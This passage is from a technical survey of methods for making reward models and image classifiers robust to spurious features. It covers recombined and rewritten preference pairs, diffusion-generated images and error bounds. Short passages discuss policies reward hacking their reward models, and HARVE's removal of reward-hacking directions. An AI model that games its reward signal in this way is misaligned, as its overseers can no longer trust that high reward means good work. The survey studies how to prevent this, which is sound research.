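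The rules would produce almost ten million new pairs from 700,000 human preference pairs, but most would be too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those for which the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training pairs, including the originals. The filter probably favours pairs that go against that model's shortcuts. In the final set, the chosen answers were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones.

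Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with a known better answer, rose from 80.6% to 84.2% with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train assistants with direct preference optimisation, then compared the assistants' answers with GPT-4's. ODIN, an earlier method, learns a separate score for length and discards it, without adding any data.

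| Reward model | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 characters |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 1,559 characters |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 1,722 characters |
| RRM | 52.5% | 1,723 characters |

ODIN achieved more than three quarters of RRM's gain and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (8.39 against 8.31). If length is the only concern, new pairs add little. But RRM also covers spurious features that nobody has identified in advance. To test this, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen training answers. The ordinary reward model then favoured answers with that phrase much more than RRM did.

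Before RRM, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) described a similar "random pairing", which weakened the correlation between length and score in preliminary tests. Balancing the data by length was less reliable and left the correlation strong on one dataset.

Recombination has two weaknesses. The new pairs mostly teach relevance, because in none of them is a short, relevant answer preferred to a long, relevant one. The rules can also mislabel pairs for harmful requests. Suppose people rejected an answer that explains how to make a weapon. A refusal taken from another harmful request would be a good reply here, but the rules treat it as irrelevant and label the weapon instructions as the better answer.

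This may explain why the results on safety disagree. In Liu and colleagues' test, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. When Lu, Yang and colleagues repeated the method on 70,000 pairs from the same collection in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. They had to adapt the ties to a Bradley–Terry model, which may account for part of the difference.

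### Rewriting answers one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add a generator. Their method, Crome, has a language model change the core features of an answer, which they call causal attributes:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its two answers and lists five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
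2. For each attribute, it writes an improved version of the rejected answer and a worse version of the chosen one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The improved version beats its original, and the original beats its worse version.
4. Some pairs, both original and rewritten, get an unrelated question and the label "tie".
5. An ordinary reward model filters the new pairs, much as in RRM.

Step 4 is recombination again. It is there because a rewrite that makes an answer more complete usually makes it longer too, and the reward model could learn the length instead. For a tie, the loss is

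$$L_{tie} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting the spurious features. One variant paraphrased an answer and labelled the two versions a tie. Another rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but keep its own style. The second variant gave the best results on altered answers, while the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. All the variants with ties did better than rewriting without ties.

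The generator also determines which features count as core. When a user asked for a table of the causes of global warming, the generator's list of core features included format and conciseness. Format matters for that request, but listing a spurious feature as core would train the reward model to use it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead had GPT-4o add a named spurious feature to only the rejected answer in each pair. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but rose by about four points for flattery and five for lists. The models had not overvalued flattery or lists before, so the new pairs taught them to penalize these features rather than ignore them. Including tied pairs in the training data might have prevented this.

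### Rewriting against recombination

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM. Both methods started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and added similar amounts of data. The last column below shows accuracy on reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench texts with typos, paraphrases, extra punctuation and similar changes that should not affect which response is preferred. The models started from Gemma-2-9B, and the figures are averages over three runs.

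| Reward model | RewardBench | Difficult chat | Safety | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 72.7% |

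Crome's largest advantage is in safety, where it gained more than ten points over RRM. In difficult chat, RRM sometimes did better.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the generator's knowledge. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini in generating the rewrites for the pairwise model, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on altered answers. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as evidence that the method itself works, but more than half of the lead on altered answers depended on the stronger generator. They did not test a simpler use of Gemini, such as having it judge new pairs of ordinary answers.

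The Crome experiments used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers a fixed model wrote to each prompt, rather than to train an assistant. With 32 answers per prompt, harmful requests got a harmful answer 42.1% of the time with the ordinary reward model, 41.7% with RRM and 39.4% with Crome. This difference is much smaller than the one on the safety benchmark.

None of these comparisons includes worst-group accuracy, which would require grouping the test pairs by a feature such as whether the better answer is longer or shorter. RewardBench groups its pairs by subject, so a higher score on difficult chat doesn't show which shortcut the reward model relies on less.

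### Successors that add no preference pairs

The hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, is closer to a worst-group test because the better answer in each pair has the plainer style. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-4B got only 41.3% of these pairs right, which is worse than guessing. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 50.0% by reweighting the training pairs. It uses fixed rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the chosen answer, and gives a pair less weight if its score margin then changes a lot. Accuracy on the easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, stayed at about 91%. The weights have to be updated as the model learns, since weights computed once before training lowered accuracy on the hard pairs to 38.5%.

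Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, measures how well a second model can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. Padding and flattery do not make the prompt easier to reconstruct, so CARP can use the reconstruction error to correct the reward model's training in favour of relevant answers. On RewardBench, CARP reached 86.8% against RRM's 85.9% with a 9-billion-parameter model, but 74.5% against 75.5% with a 2-billion-parameter one. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini lengthened answers and then shortened them again. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher 24.6% of the time and CARP 48.0%, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect.

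*HARVE* (2026) resembles last-layer retraining. It uses a small set of matched good and reward-hacking answers to find the directions in the network's features associated with hacking, then removes them from the final scoring layer. Across eight reward models, this worked better than fine-tuning.

### When rewriting is worth its cost

Crome needs about 600,000 rewrites to produce 60,000 pairs, and its filter discards most of them, whereas RRM recombines existing answers and needs no rewrites. Recombination is therefore the better starting point, especially since Liu and colleagues showed that it greatly improved a trained assistant, which Crome does not show for rewriting. Rewriting is worth adding when a strong generator is available and the remaining errors concern safety or factual quality, which borrowed answers cannot teach. If length is the only bias to correct, even recombination may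 be unnecessary.

A generator may also be more useful for finding a reward model's mistakes than for rewriting every answer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that get a high score from one reward model and a low score from another. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected answers, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. Assistants could then be trained with the resulting reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

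## Generating images that separate an object from its setting

Changing only the setting is harder in a photograph than in a sentence, where a language model can replace one phrase and leave the rest alone. Image generators also tend to draw objects in their usual settings. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, prompted Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, for a waterbird on land. More than half of their sample pictures contained water, even when the prompt listed water as something to avoid. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, found the same problem with dog sleds, which usually came with dogs even when they prompted for a sled without one.

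Four methods deal with this problem. *From Fake to Real* keeps plain prompts but changes how the classifier trains on the pictures. Clustered DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator, DDB repaints part of a real photograph, and ASPIRE also identifies which setting to change.

### Synthetic images first, real images second

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, argue that adding synthetic images to a biased dataset creates a new shortcut:

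1. In the real images, the setting predicts the label.
2. A network can tell synthetic images from real ones, because diffusion models leave faint traces in the pictures they produce.
3. Adding synthetic images does not change the real ones. Among real images, the setting still predicts the label as well as before.
4. A network that detects both the setting and the source of an image can therefore use the two together to predict the label.

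In Waterbirds, for example, a generator could balance the backgrounds by adding 3,314 landbirds on water and 1,001 waterbirds on land:

| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Real, land | 3,498 | 56 |
| Real, water | 184 | 1,057 |
| Synthetic, land | 0 | 1,001 |
| Synthetic, water | 3,314 | 0 |

Each background now has 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, so the background alone does not predict the label. Whether an image is real or synthetic does not predict it either, because about 77% of the birds are landbirds in both sets. The two together do predict the label, because a rule that picks the usual bird for the background in real images and the other bird in synthetic ones labels 8,870 of the 9,110 images correctly, or 97%. On real test photographs, this rule uses only the background and has a worst-group accuracy of zero. If the generator also made the two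 classes equal in size, whether an image is real or synthetic would predict the label by itself, since most of the added birds would be waterbirds.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added images can prevent this. Let $B$ be the setting, $G$ the source (real or synthetic) and $Y$ the label. If one setting is more common in one class and another setting is more common in another class, every augmented dataset has

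$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

The proof compares real images on water and real images on land, each as a share of all images of one kind of bird. Among waterbirds, the water share starts out larger. Adding synthetic waterbirds shrinks both shares by the same factor, so the water share stays larger. Among landbirds, the land share stays larger for the same reason. The two shares therefore can't both be the same for waterbirds and landbirds, as they would be if setting and source together carried no information about the label.

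The theorem shows that a shortcut exists, but not that networks use it. To use it, a network would have to combine two features, which may be less likely because networks tend to learn simple features first.

To avoid the problem, Qraitem and colleagues keep the two sources apart:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group, with prompts that name the class and the spurious feature.
2. Train the classifier on the synthetic images only.
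3. Fine-tune it on the real images, either in the standard way or with a method such as group DRO.

Each stage uses images from only one source, so the source can't help predict the label. But the real images in step 3 are still as biased as before, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn the shortcut from them. The method relies on the network keeping what it learned in pretraining during that step. They list learning rates for it as low as $10^{-9}$, which barely change the network.

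### How well the separation works

Qraitem and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the label is whether a person is smiling and the spurious feature is gender. In UTKFace, the label is gender and the spurious feature is age. SpuCo Animals has large and small dogs and two kinds of bird, each usually shown in a particular setting. The team varied the share of images with the usual pairing from 90% to 99.9%.

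The two-stage method averaged 70.3% worst-group accuracy over all of these settings, compared with 52.6% for training on the real images and a balanced synthetic set together. Much of that difference disappears if group labels are available. Applying a remedy such as group DRO to every combination of setting and source raised the mixed-data score to 69.0%. The same kind of remedy added about three points to the two-stage method.

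They also looked for direct signs of the new shortcut. On SpuCo Animals, the worst-group accuracy of the network trained on the mixture was 28 points below its average over groups on real images, but 10 points below on synthetic ones. The network evidently depended on the setting more when the image was real, which is consistent with the argument. A plot of its internal features showed real and synthetic images in separate clusters after mixed training, and closer together after two-stage training. The plot is weaker evidence, because a network can represent the source of an image without using it to choose a label.

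Their ablations show that the order of the stages and the balance of the synthetic images both matter:

| Dataset | Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SpuCo Animals | Real images only | 30.6% |
| SpuCo Animals | Synthetic images only | 51.2% |
| SpuCo Animals | Real, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| SpuCo Animals | Synthetic, then real | 72.6% |
| CelebA-HQ | Real images only | 58.9% |
| CelebA-HQ | Synthetic with the same bias as the real data, then real | 69.6% |
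| CelebA-HQ | Synthetic from prompts that leave out gender, then real | 77.6% |
| CelebA-HQ | Balanced synthetic, then real | 82.3% |

Pretraining on synthetic faces with the original bias gained almost eleven points, so part of the benefit comes from having more pictures of faces. Prompts that left out gender produced 80% of the full gain. Stable Diffusion does not generate men and women equally often, but its pictures were apparently less biased than the training data. Naming the spurious feature therefore helped but was not essential for smiling faces. It would probably matter more for waterbirds, which Stable Diffusion rarely generates away from water.

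The advantage over mixing also held with a vision transformer in place of ResNet-50 (82.8% against 60.1% on CelebA-HQ) and with deliberately blurred and noisy synthetic images.

### One generator per cluster

When Basu and colleagues reran *From Fake to Real*, it did less well. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.5%, above the 63.7% of standard training, but on UTKFace it was 67.4%, below the 74.3% of standard training. They attribute this to the generated images, which look unlike the training images, and to the fine-tuning step, which retrains the whole network on biased data. The mismatch between generated and training images is especially large for Waterbirds, whose images are collages.

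Their own method uses DreamBooth, a technique that fine-tunes an image generator on a few pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, and ties the subject to a new word in the prompt. DreamBooth works best with three to five pictures of the same thing. The blond men in CelebA are many different people, so Basu and colleagues split each group into clusters of similar images:

1. Sort the training images into groups by label and spurious feature.
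2. Cluster the images within each group by their CLIP features. CLIP is a network that measures how well pictures and text match.
3. Fine-tune a separate DreamBooth model on each cluster. With three clusters per group, Waterbirds needs 12 models. CelebA has 20 clusters per group and needs 80.
4. Generate 5,000 images per group. Keep the 75% that best match both the class name and the average real image of the group, as measured by CLIP.
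5. Train the classifier on these images, then freeze it and refit only the last layer on all the real images, drawing the classes equally often.

Step 5 resembles Deep Feature Reweighting with the data reversed. It trains the features on the balanced images and the last layer on the biased ones.

Basu and colleagues compared four ways of producing the images. They also made extreme versions of the datasets, in which 99.9% of the training images have the usual pairing. The table below gives worst-group accuracies. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters.

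| Source of the images | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, plain prompts | 74.6% | 76.4% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| LoRA, one model per group | 86.5% | 82.3% | 68.6% | 61.5% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth, one model per group | 89.3% | 82.1% | 57.9% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.9% |
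| DreamBooth, one model per cluster | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

Fine-tuning the generator clearly helps on Waterbirds, where plain prompts fail most often. Clustering helps mainly on UTKFace, where a single model for all the girls generated faces with a narrow range of ages and backgrounds, while the clustered models generated more varied ones. On Waterbirds, one model per group is enough.

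In the extreme versions, the rare groups have too few images to fine-tune on, so Basu and colleagues generated blond men with the models for blond women, by changing the prompt and leaving out the new word. This worked for birds and hair colour, but on UTKFace, where models for boys were used to generate girls, some of the results were boys, grey pictures or images unlike the dataset. The filter could not remove the images unlike the dataset, because without real images there is no group average to compare them with.

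Choosing images at random instead of filtering them lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points on all three datasets. The number of images made little difference, with scores on Waterbirds staying between 87.8% and 88.8% for totals of 5,000 to 20,000. Basu and colleagues also added a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images with the same label together. This loss had no effect on the original Waterbirds but raised the score on the extreme UTKFace from 49.6% to 60.5%.

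### Repainting the object

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *DDB*, avoid drawing a new setting at all. DDB (Diffusion Driven Balancing) takes a common image, such as a waterbird on water, and repaints only the bird. The result is a landbird on water with the original background, a label-flipping edit for pictures. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, and select the images in each class with the lowest loss. These are mostly majority images. On Waterbirds, only 8 of the 1,300 selected landbirds were on water.
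2. Learn a new prompt word for each class from 20 to 40 pictures. This technique, textual inversion, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the numbers that represent the word.
3. Have a segmentation model outline the object, given a general word such as "bird" or "animal".
4. Repaint the outlined area with Stable Diffusion, using the learned word for the other class.
5. Discard poor results, and retrain the classifier on the real and repainted images together.

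Step 4 adds noise only inside the outline. If $M$ is the area inside the outline, and $z_0$ is the generator's compressed version of the photograph, the noisy version at step $t$ has this value at each point $j$:

$$z_t(j) = \begin{cases} \sqrt{a_t}\; z_0(j) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon(j) & \text{if } j \in M \\ z_0(j) & \text{if } j \notin M \end{cases}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls as the noise increases. The background keeps its original values throughout, while the generator has to reconstruct the bird from noise and the prompt.

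Step 5 uses the biased classifier from step 1 in two tests. Its probability for the old class must fall below the average for real images of that class. The repainted area must also raise the score of the new class $i'$ by enough:

$$\rho = \sum_{k \in M} (x'_k - x_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{i'}\bigl(x + \alpha(x'-x)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the repainted one and $f_{i'}$ is the classifier's score for the new class. The formula, known as integrated gradients, divides the change in score among the pixels $k$. Since pixels outside the outline hardly change, $\rho$ is close to the total rise in the score, much like the measure DICT uses for edited sentences.

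The tests use a biased classifier, so they can reject good images. If the classifier relies only on the water, a perfect landbird on water will fail both tests, even though the classifier needs to learn from such images. The tests still helped overall. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds, from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA and from 81.2% to 80.6% on MetaShift. Many of the repainted images were faulty. On MetaShift, 299 of the 400 dogs repainted as cats failed, often because the dog was tiny or missing. On CelebA, bald people and people in hats caused problems because there was no hair to outline.

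Without the learned words, the score on Waterbirds was 88.9%. It was 90.5% with words learned from 10 pictures, 89.9% with 20, 93.0% with 30 and 90.3% with 40. The published 93.0% is the highest, and the lack of a trend suggests that luck played some part. The reported standard deviation of 0.1 points measures only the variation from retraining the classifier.

The supplement to *DDB* explains why the words are learned from pictures from minority groups. If the outline around a blond woman's hair includes her face, the generator repaints the face too. A word learned from non-blond women still produces a woman, so the edit preserves gender even when the outline is wrong.

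In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) take training images that the classifier gets wrong, keep the region that most influenced the wrong answer and repaint everything else as the true class. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 77.9%, compared with 73.5% when the generator could alter the whole image.

### Finding the misleading setting

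DDB does not need the name of the spurious feature, because it keeps everything except the object. ASPIRE tries to discover the feature, which also shows people what their classifier relies on:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, and take a random sample of the training images it gets right.
2. Have a captioning model describe each image, for example a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow.
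3. Have GPT-4 list the foreground objects (man, dogs) and the background (snow), leaving out the class itself, and suggest a contrasting background (desert).
4. Remove one object at a time from the picture, and separately replace the background. If the classifier now gives the wrong answer, record the object or background as a suspect and keep the edited image.
5. Merge similar phrases such as "dog" and "two dogs", and take the three most frequent suspects for each class.
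6. Use textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion the class from the edited images, generate new ones and retrain the classifier.

Most of the features ASPIRE flagged were plausible sources of spurious correlation. It found lakes, beaches and rivers for waterbirds, forests and branches for landbirds, and "woman" for blond people. In Hard ImageNet, a collection of 15 classes with strong spurious features, it found dogs and snow for dog sleds and the pool for swimming caps.

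Step 4 assumes that an edit leaves the core feature intact, but some edits do not. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' failure cases, removing a person also removed the spectacles the person was wearing. If the label had been "sunglasses", a changed prediction would have been correct, but ASPIRE would have recorded the person as a spurious feature. Replacing the background sometimes altered the main object. Stable Diffusion could also reintroduce the spurious correlation in step 6, as it still generated some dogs with the sleds after training on edited images.

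With standard training, ASPIRE raised worst-group accuracy from 74.4% to 78.7% on Waterbirds, from 43.4% to 50.5% on CelebA, from 42.3% to 51.6% on the dogs from SpuCo and from 12.6% to 50.1% on Hard ImageNet. Untargeted generation with a diffusion model lowered worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. The size of the gains may reflect the number of images added. Ghosh and colleagues added only as many as the minority groups already had (240 for Waterbirds), except on Hard ImageNet. Its training set has no minority images, so they added about 19,000, as many as the whole set contains.

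They also left out individual steps and averaged the results over the datasets:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8% |
| Without removing objects | 70.7% |
| Without replacing backgrounds | 66.4% |
| Edited images only, no generator | 65.8% |

Ghosh and colleagues write that leaving out the foreground step hurts more than leaving out the background step, but their own figures show the opposite. That makes sense for Waterbirds and SpuCo, where the spurious feature is the background. The generator adds six points over training on the edited images, probably because it makes them more varied and less damaged.

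### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Name of the spurious feature | Group labels for the training set | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Fake to Real* | Yes, in the prompt | Only if the second stage uses a method such as group DRO | Validation images from every group, for tuning |
| Clustered DreamBooth | Yes, to define the groups | Yes | At least a few dozen images per group, or a similar group to borrow from |
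| DDB | No | No | A word for the object, 20 to 40 minority images per class, and validation group labels for tuning |
| ASPIRE | No | No | Captions that mention the feature, and a choice of how many images to add |

If no labelled minority images are available, DDB can take them from training examples with a high loss. Low loss is a less reliable sign of a majority image. Of the 12,000 CelebA images of non-blond people that DDB selected this way, 5,125 showed women, whom Yazdan Parast and colleagues count as the minority. They note that group labels would help in this case.

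ASPIRE needs the least information, but it can only find features that a captioning model would mention, so it would probably miss a photographer's signature in the corner or a slight difference in camera quality. Its tests also used known group sizes to set the number of new images for three of the four datasets.

### Whether mixing harms the methods that mix

DDB and ASPIRE both train on real and generated images together, so the argument of Qraitem and colleagues applies to them. Basu and colleagues provide the clearest test of how much this could matter. They used the images from Clustered DreamBooth in several ways:

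| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 87.4% | 83.9% | 66.9% |
| All real images plus balanced synthetic ones, together | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| Real and synthetic together, with equal groups | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic first, then the last layer on real images | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

On CelebA, adding the real images to the synthetic ones removed nearly all of the benefit. Blond men remained rare in the mixture, because the real dataset is more than ten times as large as the set of about 15,000 synthetic images. Their rarity probably doesn't explain the loss, though, because worst-group accuracy was no better when the groups in the mixture were equal in size. Gender no longer predicted hair colour in that mixture, so a network that couldn't tell real images from synthetic ones would have had little reason to use gender. This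 is good evidence that the new shortcut is real, although adding real images did much less harm on UTKFace.

DDB should be especially vulnerable, because nearly all of its repainted landbirds are on water and its repainted waterbirds on land, as in the Waterbirds example above. It still reached 93.0%. One likely reason is that the background in a repainted image comes from a real photograph, so there are fewer traces of the generator to detect. Another is that Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on real validation images, which rules out settings that lead the network to rely on the source. They did not try training on the repainted images first, so it is unknown whether mixing lowers DDB's accuracy.

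Before any last-layer retraining, *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) also gained 4.3 to 6.1 points by adding targeted generated images to the real ones. Mixing can therefore reduce the benefit of generated images without eliminating it.

A model can also train on real and synthetic images in separate stages with the real images first. *AIM-Fair* (2025) starts with a classifier trained on biased real data and fine-tunes only selected parts of it on balanced synthetic images, which worked better than fine-tuning the whole network. This order may work because only those parts are updated, since Qraitem and colleagues got only 59.6% on SpuCo Animals when they fine-tuned on synthetic images last.

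A network that relies on whether an image is real or synthetic may still classify synthetic validation images well, so testing on them cannot reveal this shortcut. Anyone who trains on a mix of real and synthetic images needs some real minority images for testing, even if the generator needed none.

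## When generated examples should beat reweighting in theory

Reweighting avoids the errors that generators make, but it relies on very few real examples of the rare groups, such as the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. Two theories, one for edited copies and one for newly written examples, describe how small a generator's errors must be for generated examples to beat reweighting.

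### The distribution to aim for

Feder and colleagues, whose method CATO rewrites one doctor's notes in another's style, start from a causal model. The label $Y$ (a medical condition) determines the core information $X^*$. The core information and the spurious feature $C$ (the doctor) together produce the text $X$. The link between $C$ and $Y$ can differ from one hospital to the next, while everything else stays fixed. This gives a family of distributions

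$$P(Y)\;P(X^* \mid Y)\;\tilde P(C \mid Y)\;P(X \mid C, X^*)$$

in which $\tilde P(C \mid Y)$ can be anything. In one member of the family, $P_\perp$, the doctor and the condition are independent, and every doctor is equally common. According to their first lemma, the best possible classifier for $P_\perp$ also has the lowest worst-case error over the whole family. The proof has three steps:

1. A classifier that uses only $X^*$ has the same error in every member of the family, because sending patients to different doctors doesn't change how $X^*$ relates to $Y$.
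2. In $P_\perp$, the doctor's style carries no information about the condition, so the rest of the text adds nothing to $X^*$. The best classifier for $P_\perp$ therefore uses only $X^*$.
3. Any other classifier does at least as badly on $P_\perp$. Since $P_\perp$ belongs to the family, that classifier's worst case can't be better.

The lemma assumes that a classifier can recover $X^*$ exactly from the input. A dark bird in front of a dark forest breaks this assumption, because the background affects how much of the bird is visible. The model also rules out cases like the bear's fur, where the surroundings change the core feature itself.

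The lemma's worst case also differs from worst-group accuracy, because it lets the backgrounds vary but keeps the label proportions fixed. In Waterbirds, about 77% of the training birds are landbirds. Suppose 10% of each kind are too blurred to tell apart. The lemma's classifier labels all the blurred birds as landbirds, so its overall error is 2.3% but its accuracy on waterbirds is only 90%. Guessing at random on the blurred birds would raise the overall error to 5% but also raise worst-group accuracy to 95%. Getting the best worst-group accuracy may therefore require balancing the labels as well.

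### Two error bounds

Standard training minimises the error on the training distribution, not on $P_\perp$. Reweighting corrects this by giving each example the weight $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$, the same factor that Schrouff and colleagues use for balancing. Counterfactual augmentation instead creates a version of every example for each of the $K$ values of the spurious feature, and averages the loss over all of them:

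$$\hat R_{aug}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\bigl(h(\hat x_i(c)),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat x_i(c)$ is note $i$ as doctor $c$ would have written it. When $c$ is the note's real author, $\hat x_i(c)$ is the original note. If the other versions are perfect, the expected value of this average equals the error on $P_\perp$.

With a limited number of examples, both training errors can differ from the true error $R_\perp(h)$. Feder and colleagues compare two upper bounds, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The one for reweighting adapts a general result by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*:

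$$R_\perp(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

In this formula, $\hat R_w$ is the weighted training error, $d_2$ is the average squared weight (the second moment) and $d_\infty$ is the largest weight. The bound for counterfactual examples is

$$R_\perp(h) \le \hat R_{aug}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d_1(c) + \lambda$$

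where $d_1(c)$ is the total variation distance between the versions in the augmented data and the ones doctor $c$ would really have written. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The last term, $\lambda$, is a correction that should be small when the generator is good.

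The second bound has no weights because every example now helps with every value of the spurious feature. A note about a patient with pneumonia shows what pneumonia looks like in each doctor's style, even if one doctor treated nearly all such patients. The bound still divides by $N$, not $NK$, because versions of the same note aren't independent examples. Counterfactual examples add knowledge of how the spurious feature affects the text, and Feder and colleagues stress that they should not count as "more data" in the usual sense.

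### A worked example

Take a label and a spurious feature that each have two equally common values and agree 95% of the time. Each of the two common groups makes up 47.5% of the data, and each of the two rare ones 2.5%. If the two variables were independent, every group would make up 25%, so the weights are 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 and 0.25/0.025 = 10. The average squared weight is

$$d_2 = 0.95 \times 0.53^2 + 0.05 \times 10^2 \approx 5.3$$

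With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. The two penalties for reweighting are then 0.079 and 0.006, or 0.085 in total, while the corresponding penalty for counterfactual examples is 0.024. If both classifiers have the same training error, counterfactual examples have the better bound as long as the generator's error (the sum of the last two terms) stays below about 0.06.

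This allowance depends on the strength of the correlation and the amount of data:

| Agreement | Examples | Average squared weight | Largest weight | Penalty, reweighting | Penalty, counterfactual | Generator error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 95% | 500 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.311 | 0.077 | 0.234 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.061 |
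| 95% | 50,000 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 25.3 | 50 | 0.204 | 0.024 | 0.179 |

A mediocre generator can therefore be worth using when the correlation is strong and the dataset is small. With 50,000 examples, the rare groups have 1,250 members each, which is enough real data for reweighting to make most generators unnecessary. Waterbirds is close to the middle row. Its average squared weight is 4.0, its largest weight is 14.7, and the allowed generator error is about 0.055.

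CATO's simulations with artificial data followed the same pattern. Because the edits were imperfect, the best augmented classifier reached only 84.9% accuracy with about 2,000 examples and a strong correlation, compared with 93.4% for a classifier trained on the core features alone.

### Checking the formula

The definition of $d_2$ that Feder and colleagues print is the wrong way round. They divide powers of the training distribution by powers of the independent one:

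$$\sum_{y,c} \frac{P_{train}(y,c)^2}{P(y)P(c)} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{y,c} \frac{\bigl(P(y)P(c)\bigr)^2}{P_{train}(y,c)}$$

Cortes and colleagues define a weight as the target probability divided by the training probability, and show that its second moment is the sum on the right. In the worked example, that sum is 5.3, while the printed sum on the left is 1.8. If the label and spurious feature always agreed, two groups would be empty and reweighting would be impossible. The sum on the right would then correctly be infinite, but the sum on the left would be only 2. With the printed sum, the penalty for reweighting would be 0.048 and the allowed generator error 0.023, so correcting the mistake strengthens the case for counterfactual examples.

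The correction term $\lambda$ also has two definitions. In the main text, it is the extra error on $P_\perp$ of the classifier that is best for the generated data, which is zero when the generator is perfect. In the appendix proof, it is the ideal classifier's error on the generated data plus its error on $P_\perp$. With a perfect generator, that sum is twice the unavoidable error. If even the ideal classifier got 4% of cases wrong, $\lambda$ would then be 0.08, and counterfactual examples would do worse than reweighting in the worked example.

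Measuring the distance $d_1$ on texts together with their labels avoids this problem. The difference between the two error rates can't be larger than that distance, so the bound doesn't need $\lambda$. Wrong labels then count towards the allowance of 0.06. A reviewer found that 6% of UNMASK's edits had a wrong label. At that rate, wrong labels would use up about half of the allowance, because half of the examples in the augmented set are originals.

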